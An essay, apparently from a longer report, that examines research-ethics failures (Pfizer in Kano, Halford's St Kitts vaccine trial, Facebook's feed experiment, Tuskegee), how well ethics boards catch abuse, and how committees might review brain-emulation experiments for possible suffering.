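Thirty families sued Pfizer in New York in 2001 under the Alien Tort Statute, an American law of 1789 that lets foreigners sue over violations of international law. The parties spent most of the next decade arguing over whether the court could hear the case. Pfizer's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2009) argued that a private company could not be liable under the statute unless a government had known of or taken part in the failure to obtain consent. An appeals court had already allowed the case to proceed, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene in *Pfizer Inc. v. Abdullahi* (2010). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pfizer lawsuit (re administration of experimental drug in Nigeria, filed in USA)* reports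 that the parties settled in 2011. By then fifteen years had passed since the drug trial, and no American court had decided whether the parents had consented.

Nigerian authorities brought their own civil and criminal cases. The law firm McGuireWoods cites press reports of a settlement of about $75 million. Democracy Now!'s *Pfizer Targeted Nigerian Attorney General to Undermine Suit over Fatal Drug Tests* (2010) reports that, according to leaked diplomatic cables, Pfizer had hired investigators to look for evidence of corruption against the attorney general, to pressure him to drop a $6 billion claim. Even with the law on its side, a regulator in a poor country may struggle to hold a large company to account.

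### A house on St Kitts

William Halford, a professor at Southern Illinois University, made a herpes vaccine from a live, weakened virus. After learning in 2011 that he had cancer, he decided that FDA oversight would take years he might not have, and injected himself more than two dozen times. In 2013 he injected at least eight patients in hotel rooms near the campus, according to Precision Vaccinations' *Herpes Vaccine Researcher Used Hotel Rooms To Experiment on People*, which relayed reporting by the non-profit newsroom KFF Health News. In 2015 he founded Rational Vaccines with Agustín Fernández, a film-maker with no scientific training, who invested his own money. The university licensed two patents to the company.

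KFF Health News' *Desperate Quest For Herpes Cure Launched ‘Rogue’ Trial* is the main account of what followed. Between April and August 2016, 20 Americans and Britons with herpes flew to St Kitts for a planned course of three injections each, which Halford gave in a house. The company offered to reimburse some of them for flights and hotels, and promised $500 to those who completed the trial. The consent form acknowledged that Halford was disregarding FDA rules. No ethics committee in either country reviewed the trial, according to *Bypassing an IRB Review, Researchers Held Herpes Vaccine Trial on an Island*.

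One participant had ringing in his ears and slurred speech after a single dose, and said a year later that he still had both symptoms. Another had a 30-day outbreak after her second dose. Halford blamed the first participant's symptoms on a cold and at first suspected that the second had a mosquito-borne virus. The consent form promised a year of follow-up, but two people who said they had been dropped from the trial stopped receiving questionnaires. Rational Vaccines (2017) stated that 17 of the 20 participants completed the trial according to its protocol and that participants had clear procedures for reporting adverse events. Nobody can now establish whether the vaccine caused the symptoms, since Halford died in June 2017 and the company said it did not know where he had made it. Some participants had no regrets, and one thought later booster shots had helped him.

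Halford made little effort to hide the trial. In October 2016 his company announced a "stunning reduction in herpes symptoms". Reviewers for the journal Future Virology raised concerns that included the missing ethics review, Caribbean News Service reported, and the journal rejected his paper that December. A group of investors that included the billionaire Peter Thiel still put in $7 million afterwards, according to KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules*. The university's medical school did not invite an inquiry until journalists began asking questions in August 2017. It first denied responsibility, saying Halford had worked independently, and later called his actions misconduct, KFF Health News reported.

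The FDA said it had no jurisdiction over offshore trials that do not seek its approval, but that exporting an unapproved vaccine from the United States, or injecting one in the country, would fall within its powers. Halford had given one participant boosters in Illinois, so moving offshore put only part of his work outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Three recipients of the vaccine sued Rational Vaccines, according to The Scientist's *Recipients of Experimental Herpes Vaccine File Lawsuit*. The company survived and went on to develop vaccines in a way that Bloom called "by the book" in *Rational Vaccines Continues to Battle Herpes, This Time According to the Playbook*.

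### Facebook and Cornell

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw in their News Feed, the page that collects friends' posts. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some containing negative words from another. Each targeted post had between a 10 and a 90 percent chance of being hidden at a given viewing, depending on the user's identification number. Facebook hid posts at random from comparison groups. The company apparently broke no American law, according to Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014), although other countries were investigating possible data protection offences.

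People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. These effects are tiny for any one person, but the researchers counted words and did not ask anyone how they felt. Anyone who viewed Facebook in English could be selected, so the sample probably included people with depression.

PNAS published the results in June 2014, and public anger followed. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, "was under no obligation to conform" to the Common Rule when it collected the data, and that the rule did not prevent the researchers from using them. The journal's own policy, however, was to follow the Common Rule. The researchers had treated users' acceptance of Facebook's general data policy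 as informed consent. Verma was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out, but he defended the decision to publish.

The paper on Facebook's experiment credits Adam Kramer of Facebook with running it and analysing the data. Commentators often say that Cornell University did the analysis, which would have been a reason for Cornell's review board to examine the study. The paper also credits Kramer and two Cornell researchers, Jeffrey Hancock and Jamie Guillory, with designing the experiment. But Cornell said in a statement, reproduced in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), that the two took part in initial discussions and saw only results. Cornell's board concluded that Hancock was not directly engaged in human research and that no review was necessary.

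Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, had worried about ethics too. The authors told her they had Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset", and she decided not to second-guess the university's review board. But if Hancock and Guillory helped design the experiment, the data did not yet exist when they began. Retraction Watch, which tracks problems in published research, doubted further details would have changed the fact that no board had approved the study. Kramer said Facebook had been improving its internal review since 2012.

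*Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* reports that scholars still disagree about whether the experiment was wrong. Its defenders can point out that Facebook filters and tests its feed constantly, and that this test was mild and produced public knowledge. Critics answer that the researchers set out to change people's emotions and gave them no chance to refuse. Both sides could accept that the division of labour was a problem, because it lets an academic help plan an experiment that the university would otherwise have to review, leave a company to carry it out, and write up the results. The same arrangement would work for an emulation if a university neuroscientist advised on a run that took place entirely on a company's computers.

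### How much four scandals can prove

Abuse also happens in publicly funded research. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service funded and ran a study that observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors deceived the men about their condition and withheld penicillin long after it had become the standard treatment. The study ended after Peter Buxtun, a former employee whose internal complaints had achieved nothing, took the story to a journalist. The scandal led to the 1974 law that is still the basis of American research review.

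The absence of public grant conditions explains the Facebook case well, but it explains the He Jiankui and Halford cases less well, because universities employed both men and could have imposed their own conditions. In all four cases, as in Tuskegee, nobody independent of the researchers, as far as anyone has shown, both understood the experiment in advance and had the power to refuse it.

The cases also cannot show how often private research goes wrong, because nobody has counted the unreviewed experiments. Four scandals would be damning if there were fifty such experiments, but not if there were fifty thousand. Companies also run many trials with proper review, and newspapers have no reason to write about the ones that go well, so a list of scandals makes private research look worse than it is.

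The bias can also run the other way, because a list of known cases omits those nobody discovered. He Jiankui announced his results, Halford's company issued a press release, and Facebook's researchers published in a prominent journal. Only the Kano trial took a long newspaper investigation to expose. People who want credit for their work are easier to catch than a company that treats its experiments as trade secrets. Eon Systems was keen to show the public its virtual fly, but no company has the same incentive to publicise a run in which the model showed signs of distress.

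Ethics review might not have prevented these experiments. The Common Rule lets a board waive consent for some minimal-risk research, and a board might have judged that Facebook's experiment qualified. A committee in Kano might have approved the Trovan trial on condition that the researchers documented consent properly. The cases are better evidence of how people avoid review than of how much harm review prevents.

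### Which safeguard would have stopped each one

Four reforms come up repeatedly in debates about cases like these: requiring researchers to register an experiment before it starts, confirming directly with the committee that an approval is genuine, giving outsiders a right to inspect the work, and legally protecting people who report it. No court or inquiry has tested what each would have achieved, so the table gives judgements based on the facts above.

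| | Registration | Checking the approval | Inspection | Protected informant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He Jiankui | Weak; he could have registered with the forged certificate | Strong | Useful only if inspectors tested the embryos | Weak; the two colleagues convicted with him were accomplices |
| Trovan in Kano | Moderate; it would have alerted Nigerian regulators | Strong | Moderate; inspectors could have questioned parents | Moderate; Dutse talked, but years later |
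| St Kitts | Weak; Halford was avoiding regulators | None; he claimed no approval | Weak; the FDA had no jurisdiction there | Strong |
| Facebook | Moderate, but only if someone could object | None; it needed no approval | Weak; it was apparently lawful | Weak; there was no breach to report |

A phone call could have exposed the deception in each of the first two cases, if the fertility clinic had contacted the committee named on He Jiankui's certificate, or the FDA had contacted the one in Kano before the first dose. Children were dying in Kano, but delaying Pfizer's trial to check its approval would not have left them untreated. Doctors Without Borders' *Pfizer Falsely Claims MSF Involvement in the Company's Unethical 1996 Drug Trials* points out that proven treatments were available, and the charity was already giving approved antibiotics at the same hospital.

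Checking that a study has ethics approval doesn't show that the committee reviewed it well, and an American commercial committee once approved a study that government investigators had invented. Checking would also have done nothing on St Kitts, where there was no approval to check. The best chance to stop the trial there came from Terri Warren, a nurse in Oregon whom Halford asked to help with it in 2016. She had worked with him on an earlier, approved study, but she disliked his new methods and refused. Journalists do not say that she reported him, and it isn't clear who would have acted if she had. The university's review board had authority over Halford as an employee, so a confidential way to report him to the board, with a duty on the board to investigate, might have stopped him before anyone flew out for the trial. Participants needed protection too, because most of the five who spoke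 to KFF Health News said they feared retaliation from the company.

Any of the four reforms might have failed to stop Facebook. Registration would have let outsiders criticise the plan before the company tried it on 689,003 people, but Facebook could have gone ahead anyway unless someone had the legal power to block it.

### What carries over to emulation

Facebook is the closest precedent for an emulation company, because neither needs anyone's approval to run its experiment. Checking for forged certificates helps only where the law requires a certificate. If a country did require ethics review of emulation, the Shenzhen and Kano cases suggest that the committee should send its decision directly to whoever supplies the brain, the scans or the computing power. All four projects depended on outsiders. He Jiankui needed hospital doctors, Pfizer needed a hospital, Halford needed his university's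 patents, and the Facebook researchers needed a journal if they wanted scientific credit.

That dependence would weaken once a company had its data. Halford had to fly 20 people to St Kitts and keep them there for each injection. A company could send a finished emulation abroad as a file and run it without recruiting anyone, so there might be no nurse to refuse and no volunteers to compare symptoms.

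Emulation research differs most from these cases in who can complain. The families in Kano sued, and the St Kitts participants gave interviews and hired a lawyer. The Facebook users could object only after the results appeared. An emulation of part of a brain might have no language. A complete one might be able to speak, but its operator would decide who heard it and could restart it from an earlier state. Even if a complaint got out, the company could dismiss it as a faithful imitation of human behavior. The dead donor could not object either, just as the customers of failed cryonics firms could not, but relatives could if they found out.

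Employees would therefore often be the only witnesses. Tuskegee shows that one employee can achieve a great deal, but that it can take a long time. Employees may also own shares in the company or disagree about whether the system can suffer, so a law protecting informants would not be enough by itself. Inspection would have contributed little in most of the four historical cases, but it matters much more for emulation, because an inspector with access to a run's records would not have to wait for the subject or anyone else to speak up.

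## How well do ethics committees catch abuse?

He Jiankui, Pfizer, Halford and Facebook all ran experiments without an independent committee's approval, so their cases show little about how well such committees prevent harm. A committee's effectiveness depends on what it can find out, who pays it, and what happens when an applicant lies. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which has had a national review system since the 1970s but has hardly measured whether it works.

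### From submission to suspension

Suppose Larkfield wants recordings from living brains to improve its model. Surgeons who treat severe epilepsy sometimes place electrodes in a patient's brain to find where the seizures start, and Larkfield asks these patients to let it add an experimental electrode. The FDA regulates the electrode as a medical device, so Larkfield needs approval from an institutional review board even though it receives no public money. A board must have at least five members from varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution.

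Larkfield first submits a protocol, which is the full plan of the study, along with the consent form and the researchers' qualifications. The board's staff then sort the study by risk. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, describes the categories. Some work, such as anonymous surveys, is exempt. If the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than in daily life or a routine medical examination, one experienced member can review the study alone. A study that puts an experimental electrode in the brain goes to the full board, and a majority of members must attend, including at least one non-scientist.

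The board considers the risks, the choice of patients and the consent form, then approves the study, rejects it or requires changes. For example, it might require Larkfield to tell patients that their recordings will go into a commercial model of the brain. Once the study begins, the board must review it at least once a year. Larkfield must report unexpected problems and get the board's agreement before changing the protocol. The board can suspend or end its approval if patients suffer serious harm or the company breaks the conditions.

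Ethics committees work almost entirely on paper. Members can read the consent form, but they take it on trust that staff explain it properly, that the earlier animal tests took place and that the company reports every problem. Visits to the research site would help. GAO questioned 11 organisations that run committees, too few to represent the whole country. Four of the five attached to institutions said routine visits were part of their system, compared with two of the six independent ones. Two of the other independent organisations said they expected the study's sponsor to oversee the site and report violations, which means relying on the company whose study they are supposed to check.

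A death in Texas in 2002 shows how much can go wrong after a board approves a trial. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz 2009), testimony to Congress by GAO's head of special investigations, describes a 47-year-old man in a trial of an antipsychotic drug who had fever, severe diarrhoea and kidney failure for 22 days before his heart stopped. The drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the board had not made sure that participants knew about them. The lead researcher had also repeatedly handed control of the trial to a man with no American medical licence. The board could have caught the omission by comparing the label with the consent form, but somebody would have had to visit the trial to learn who was really running it.

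### Boards that the applicant pays

Most American boards belong to universities or hospitals. A company without a university partner usually hires an independent board, which reviews other organisations' research for a fee. Only 2 percent of boards are independent, but GAO found that they reviewed 25 percent of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021, when they overtook the universities. The pandemic had closed many university laboratories by then, which may have exaggerated the last part of the rise. Two firms backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92 percent of the independent boards' share in 2021.

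Companies like independent boards because they are fast. Two of them told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18. Independent boards can be fast without being careless because they can pay their members and meet several times a week. University boards mostly rely on unpaid professors and may spend time improving a study's design as well as checking its safety.

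The fee is more worrying, because a board that often rejects protocols may lose clients. Three of the experts GAO interviewed thought for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve protocols, and to do so quickly, to satisfy clients. Some boards try to prevent this by barring members from owning shares in the company that runs the board and by keeping sales staff out of meetings. University boards have a similar problem, since their employers want research grants. Individual members also have conflicts of interest. In a 2015 paper cited by GAO, Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed board members at academic institutions and found that a quarter of those who reported conflicts had voted on a protocol in which they had one.

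FDA inspections give some support to the worry about private boards. Between 2010 and 2021, inspectors found violations serious enough for official action in 4 percent of all inspections, but in 7 percent of those at independent boards. The rate was highest, at 10 percent, for boards belonging to private organisations such as research foundations and companies that do not provide medical care. An in-house board at Larkfield would be in that group. But the most common faults in the FDA's warning letters were poor minutes and missing written procedures, so the figures are better evidence of bad record-keeping than of danger to participants.

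### A fictitious device and three real boards

GAO's investigators tested the system undercover in 2008 and 2009. They invented a medical device company with a mailbox for an address, and a product for surgeons to leave inside women after an operation to help them heal. The product matched several of the FDA's published examples of devices that pose a significant risk. They wrote a vague protocol from material they found online, forged a CV and a medical licence for the lead researcher, and sent the application to three independent boards.

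One board, which advertised a "triple check" for quality and had approved trials for major drug companies, unanimously approved a study of a device that the investigators falsely claimed the FDA had already cleared. The board did not search the FDA's public database, which would have shown no such clearance. It described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe" and asked for little more than a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand.

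One of the other two boards asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol, and the other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would mark his incisions. The investigators could provide neither. They withdrew the application from both boards and later telephoned to ask what the reviewers had thought of it. An employee of one board called it "junk", and a member of the other said it was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence.

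The test shows that a bad applicant needs only one lenient board. A real company could have ignored the two boards that objected and begun operating on women with the third's approval. The investigators picked these three boards because their initial paperwork looked light, so the test cannot show how often boards fail.

The investigators also invented a board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a protocol for adding a clinic to a trial that involved invasive surgery. The research was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, so the fake board could have approved it without registering with any federal agency. Since July 2009, boards that review research on FDA-regulated products have had to register, but a board that reviews only private research the FDA doesn't regulate still doesn't have to. A company could therefore set up its own board and website and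 write itself an approval letter for an emulation.

Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services, which keeps the register, told Kutz's team that they did not check whether the information in it was true. They expected that anyone who lied would probably be caught later, when applying for federal money, but a company that never applies would not be caught this way.

ProPublica identified the board that approved the device as Coast IRB of Colorado, which admitted that it had been "mistaken despite the best of intentions". Coast agreed to take on no new FDA-regulated studies, and Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that Coast announced its closure that April. A board can therefore face severe consequences once a bad approval becomes public, but it took a congressional inquiry to expose this one.

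### Agreement, inspection and results

When a trial ran at several hospitals, each hospital's board used to review the same protocol, which let researchers compare the boards' decisions. They generally found that boards disagreed about how risky a study was and what the consent form should tell people. Some of this variation is reasonable, since hospitals serve different patients. The disagreement in the 2009 test is harder to excuse, because the protocol contained no evidence that the device was safe. Boards can also agree and still be wrong, as when all three in that test accepted a forged medical licence.

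Such comparisons are becoming rarer. Since 2020 the Common Rule has required most federally supported studies at several American sites to use a single board. This saves months of duplicated work but removes the chance that a second board will notice what the first missed.

Experts also sometimes disagree about what a board should have decided. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 American sites gave premature babies lower or higher levels of oxygen, both within accepted guidelines. More babies died in the lower-oxygen group, and more babies in the higher-oxygen group developed an eye disease that can cause blindness. In 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections, which enforces the Common Rule for the health department, found that the board at the lead university had approved consent forms that left out reasonably foreseeable risks. The office then suspended enforcement until it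 could explain what "reasonably foreseeable" meant. It published draft guidance in 2014 and, according to GAO, had not finished it by January 2023. If specialists need that long to agree on which risks to babies were foreseeable, a board reviewing research on an emulation has little hope of an agreed answer.

Federal inspectors visit few boards. GAO counted an average of 133 FDA inspections a year from 2010 to 2021, which reached roughly 13 percent of the organisations that run boards. The Office for Human Research Protections averaged about seven a year, less than 1 percent of the boards it oversees, and had only three or four staff working on compliance. The Office's visits are more thorough than the FDA's. Eight to ten inspectors read 30 to 50 study files and sit in on a meeting, while the FDA may read only three files. About half of the Office's routine inspections found that a board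 had broken the rules. Both agencies choose whom to inspect partly by how many studies each board reports, and those numbers are unreliable. One organisation with eight boards reported their combined number of studies for each one.

Even a perfect inspection would show only that a board followed its procedures. GAO found that neither agency had assessed how well boards protect the people in the studies they approve, although the health department's inspector general had urged work on this in 1998. Protection is hard to measure because if nobody is hurt in a trial, the board may have done its job well, the doctors may have been careful, or the drug may have been harmless. The department considered a national database of injuries that could be used to compare boards, but dropped the idea after many people doubted that the numbers would be meaningful.

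Researchers have proposed indirect measures, including sending boards mock protocols with known ethical problems to see how many they find. That would make the 2009 test routine. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to bring experts together on the question. PRIM&R (2023), an association of research ethics professionals, reported that the department's advisory committee spent much of a meeting on it that March.

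### Neuralink's animal panel

Emulation companies might prefer to review themselves, as Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, already does when it tests its devices on pigs, sheep and monkeys. The Animal Welfare Act requires a committee to approve such experiments but lets the company appoint its members. Reuters' *At Musk's brain-chip startup, animal-testing panel is rife with potential conflicts* (2023) reports that 19 of the 22 members were Neuralink employees in late 2022. The chair ran the company's animal-care programme, and several members worked under her in their ordinary jobs. One source told Reuters that this discouraged them from disagreeing with her.

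Neuralink had previously worked with the University of California, Davis, whose committee oversaw the experiments. In 2019 the university's monitoring found an animal-welfare incident, and the committee made Neuralink change its protocols and training. Neuralink ended the partnership in 2020. One current and one former employee said the company had found the university slow and bureaucratic. Three people familiar with Neuralink's new in-house committee told Reuters that it let the company speed up its experiments, as Musk wanted.

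Company records show that Neuralink killed about 250 sheep, pigs and primates in 2021 and 2022. That number does not prove mistreatment, because researchers usually kill animals after such tests to examine them. A more troubling case is a 2021 mistake in which staff put devices of the wrong size into 25 of 60 pigs, which employees said better preparation could have prevented.

Neuralink did not respond to Reuters' questions. Four days after the story appeared, the company published *The Role of the Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee* (2023), a defence that did not mention Reuters. It argues that employees know the research and the animals better than outsiders do, and that universities also fill their committees with their own staff. It adds that an outside contractor has a financial conflict too, since it may approve whatever a client wants in order to keep the business. Members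 must step aside when the committee considers a project that they or their close relatives work on.

That rule does not address the main conflict of interest. Every full-time employee owns a stake in Neuralink and could profit if the experiments go quickly. A professor who reviews a colleague's study rarely stands to gain as much from it. The company's published roster listed nine voting members, including two outsiders, a special-education teacher and a web developer. If owning shares disqualified a member, only those two could have voted.

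The Department of Agriculture, which enforces the Act, told Reuters it had found no conflicts of interest in ten inspections since 2020. The regulations bar a member with a "conflicting interest" from voting but do not define the term, and former officials said the department seldom objects unless members vote on their own experiments. Delcianna Winders, a specialist in animal law, counted eight citations for conflicts at research laboratories in more than 11,000 inspections over a decade, and none led to a penalty. Neuralink may therefore have followed the rules as the department reads them. If a country required emulation companies to have ethics committees but let them choose the members, it could expect the companies to form similar committees without breaking the law.

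### What committees do well

A count of the abuses that committees catch leaves out those they prevent. A researcher who knows that a committee will read the protocol may drop a reckless idea before writing it down, and nobody can count these abandoned experiments. The forgeries in Shenzhen and Kano are indirect evidence of this deterrence, since neither man would have needed a false certificate unless a missing one could cause trouble.

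Committees also improve studies that go ahead. To answer the questions the two stricter boards asked in 2009, an honest company would have had to produce its animal results and think through its surgery before operating on anyone. Researchers often make such improvements before they apply, because they know what the board will ask. This would be valuable in emulation, where a well-meaning team of engineers may have no experience of research ethics and may never have considered whether a test could cause suffering.

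Neuralink is also right that expertise close to the work is useful, since somebody who has never handled a monkey may not recognise a poor plan for controlling its pain. But the Davis committee had expertise too, and it did not depend on Neuralink's share price. A committee can therefore be knowledgeable without being staffed by the company, if there are enough outside specialists.

These benefits depend mostly on applicants being honest or afraid of getting caught. Committees are much less effective against applicants who lie, because they have few ways to check what they are told. This is a reason to support committees with inspectors rather than abolish them.

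### Who should review emulation work

The National Academies advise that stem cell committees include scientists, experts in law and ethics, and a member of the public from outside the institution. *Ethical review key considerations for organoid applications in biomedical research* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) recommends specialised review of brain organoid studies, with experts in neuroscience and ethics. This recommendation is informed opinion, based on 86 articles about the ethics of organoids rather than on a trial of different kinds of committee. An emulation committee would need further changes, because the research subject may be software rather than human tissue and the applicant will often be a company.

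Most of a committee's voting members should come from outside the company and own no part of it or its competitors. These outside members should also be a majority of those present at each vote. American rules require a board to have an unaffiliated member but allow it to vote when that person is absent. Company scientists could explain the work and then leave before the discussion, so that the committee has their expertise but makes the decision without them.

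The company should pay a fixed fee in advance, whether the committee approves the plan, rejects it or asks for repeated changes. This would not be enough if the company could choose its committee, since the members would still want its next application. A public body or an industry fund could collect the fees and assign the cases. It should also tell each committee about any earlier refusal, so that a company could not keep applying until it found a lenient committee.

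The committee would need at least two neuroscientists, preferably with different views on whether computation alone can produce feeling, so that both emulations and organoids were scrutinized. The neuroscientists would need to judge whether the modelled part of the brain includes circuits involved in pain or fear, and whether a planned test would activate those circuits.

Computing specialists would notice problems that a neuroscientist might not think to ask about. If a protocol described a one-hour run of a single model, a specialist would ask whether the software starts hundreds of copies to try different settings, whether an hour on the clock means a week for the model, and what happens to a copy when a run crashes.

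One committee member should have the job of arguing for the system under study. American research on prisoners, who may find it hard to refuse, has a similar safeguard. A board reviewing a federally funded study of prisoners must include a prisoner or someone able to represent them. An advocate for an emulation should not have a veto, because she would know far less about what her client wants, if it wants anything, and it might feel nothing. She would make the best case that the run could cause suffering and propose a gentler way of getting the same data, and the committee would have to answer her in writing before approving the plan. If a different member did this each year, no one would become known as the person who always objects.

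These seats may be hard to fill. Few people understand emulation well, and many of them work for the companies or hold shares in them. A national committee could draw on university neuroscientists and engineers from other industries, and it would need far fewer specialists than separate committees at each company would.

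## What should reviewers require before an emulation is run?

Suppose Larkfield asks to run its model of the dead engineer's cortex. Even if the review committee has all the specialists it needs, none of them can tell whether the model will feel anything, so they need a rule for acting without knowing. Most discussion of this problem starts from a rule published in 2014 by Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who once ran computer simulations of neural networks.

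### Treating the copy like the original

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposed a principle of analogy for virtual animals. A researcher should assume that an emulated animal "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it as she would treat the original animal. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. The researcher should act as if the emulated mouse might feel the pinch, whether or not she believes it does, until she has good reason to think otherwise.

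In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg described two signs that a model may not be conscious. If its internal electrical activity looks nothing like the real animal's, it is probably a poor copy. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the model is not conscious, although he found that case more worrying because the model is closer to a real brain. A committee could therefore ask Larkfield to compare a short test run with recordings from living cortex. If the company wanted an exemption, it would have to argue that its model was too crude to feel anything while telling customers that the same model was faithful.

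For human emulations, the same reasoning leads to much heavier duties. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that an emulation's suffering would be as bad as a human being's, and that people who doubt whether emulated humans feel should assume that they do. If doctors may not let a patient in some condition die, nobody may switch off an emulation in the same condition. Early scans may have flaws, so the first human emulations could have brain damage. Sandberg foresaw a growing number of emulated "patients" who would use up resources, teach researchers nothing and have no realistic chance of a cure. Engineers normally build many bad prototypes before a good one, but on this view, a laboratory that did so with human emulations would owe care to every prototype.

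Sandberg's main practical proposal for animal emulations is a virtual painkiller, in which a programmer leaves out the signals that correspond to pain or builds the model without pain systems. He thinks this could work far better than a drug. For human emulations, he suggested strict privacy and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, because anyone with access to the computer could otherwise erase, alter or secretly copy the emulation. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes a passage in which he adds that encryption or tamper-resistant chips might help.

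Virtual painkillers would not remove all suffering. Pain can begin inside the brain, as it does in some stroke patients who feel severe pain in an uninjured limb, so cutting the signals from a simulated body may not be enough. An animal can also be frightened, hungry or confused without being in pain. Some of the most valuable experiments would study pain itself, so a laboratory would have to leave the pain pathways on. For each run, the committee should therefore allow only the distress circuits the experiment needs.

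### Two objections

Some critics think these precautions are pointless because a simulation cannot feel. In Chomanski's summary, Eric Mandelbaum suggests that consciousness may arise from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms, and so may depend on the brain's physical makeup.

The principle of analogy can still hold despite this objection, as long as there is a real chance that Mandelbaum is wrong. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) similarly hold that a system merits moral consideration if, on the evidence we have, there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests. Researchers can often leave out a pain signal with little loss, and including it could be terrible if the model feels.

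Caution alone would also justify protecting spreadsheets, however, since nobody can prove that a spreadsheet feels nothing. An emulation deserves more concern than a spreadsheet because it resembles a brain, but Mandelbaum doubts that this kind of resemblance is enough. Sandberg's examples of contrary evidence do not answer him, because they concern the model's activity, and a model could copy a brain's activity perfectly and still run on the wrong hardware for feeling anything.

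Theories of consciousness do not settle the matter either. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) supports the idea that an accurate insect emulation might be conscious by citing integrated information theory, which tries to state mathematically what a physical system needs to have experiences. But Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, and Christof Koch have argued that an ordinary digital computer would not be conscious even if it simulated a human brain perfectly, because the theory is about the machine's physical connections and not its program. A committee can still ask how much biology a model includes. Sandberg and Mandelbaum both think a model that treats each neuron as a simple switch gives less cause for concern than one that also reproduces the chemistry inside each cell.

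The other objection is that the principle would halt harmless modelling. Sandberg once switched off his office computer and wondered whether he had killed something by deleting a neural network. He decided that the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he was crushing underfoot. He does not want emulation research to stop, and his principle requires only as much care for an emulation as for the original animal. Even the strictest laboratory standards place few restrictions on work with insects or worms, so a fly emulation would need little permission. Animal research rules also allow painful experiments on mice for a good enough reason. Metzinger (2013) starts from a stricter principle of avoiding artificial suffering, and Chomanski reads him as favouring a ban on research into artificial consciousness, which would be a decision for lawmakers rather than for one committee.

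The objection is much stronger for work with no counterpart in an animal laboratory. To fit a mouse model to its data, software might try 10,000 sets of parameters overnight and discard all but the best. Carboncopies lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical issues on the way to whole brain emulation. If every candidate counted as a mouse, Larkfield would have to justify nearly 10,000 deaths after each run, and no modelling team could work like that. The committee needs a way to scale its requirements to the risk.

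Reviewers also should not base an emulated animal's protections on those the law gives the real animal. Chomanski considers extending the US Animal Welfare Act to emulated animals, but the Act does not protect real laboratory mice, so emulated ones would get no protection either. Sandberg's principle concerns what people morally owe the animal, so it can apply even where the law provides no protection.

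Some modellers write as if the question did not arise. In 2024, Jung and colleagues used a supercomputer to simulate the brain networks involved in the progression of Parkinson's disease, and remarked in passing that virtual interventions have no limitations, unlike interventions on living human subjects. Bradley and Saad cite this work and reply in a footnote that researchers are exploring large brain simulations as tools for studying illness, often apparently without any ethical reflection.

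The remark is fair as a comment on what is practical, because a modeller can cut any connection in a simulated brain and restore it a second later. It is also nearly right about the law. There is little reason to think that today's disease models feel anything. Sandberg told Ars Technica that no existing simulation worried him, though he expected that to change within a few years. The risk is that a team that has damaged crude models for years without thinking about it will keep doing so as the models improve. Reviewers therefore need to decide in advance what should make a team pause and reconsider.

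### Signs that call for closer review

A marker of sentience is an observable feature that counts as evidence that a system can feel. For instance, if an injured animal gives up food to protect a wound, and stops doing so after a painkiller, most scientists would take that as some evidence of pain. A committee can require a laboratory that observes a marker to pause and ask for a closer review, even if the marker does not prove sentience.

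The Nuffield Council on Bioethics uses biological complexity in roughly this way when it advises against legislating on neural organoids for now but wants the question kept under review. Researchers already fuse organoids that model different brain regions into larger structures called assembloids, so complexity can increase in steps that a committee could notice. China's guidelines instead make the laboratory responsible for monitoring, but they don't set a threshold.

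A committee reviewing an emulation could combine the two approaches. Before the run, the laboratory would write down which markers it will monitor and what reading will stop the work. If it set these rules afterwards, a team with an exciting result would be tempted to dismiss a worrying reading as noise. The threshold can be low, because a false alarm delays the work by only a few days, which is much less serious than the harm that could follow a missed warning.

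One candidate is a test that doctors use to study unresponsive patients. They send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measure how complex the electrical response is. The response is complex in people who are awake or dreaming, and much simpler in dreamless sleep and under several anaesthetics. Larkfield could apply an equivalent pulse to its model in software. The test works in people because waking patients can confirm that they were conscious, but there is no emulation known to be conscious to calibrate it against. A complex response would still be a reason to pause, although a simple one would not show that the run was safe.

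Neuron counts are easier to write into a rule, but they are a poor marker of consciousness. A limit based on them would apply to a supercomputer model of the cerebellum that Bradley and Saad mention, but not to CyberChild, a simulated infant designed by the neuroscientist Rodney Cotterill. The cerebellum model has about 68 billion neurons, which is most of the number in a human brain, yet people born without a cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, are conscious. CyberChild had only 21 neurons in each brain region, but it linked many regions together and connected them to a simulated body that could cry, which arguably makes it more like an animal than a huge sheet of generic cortex would be.

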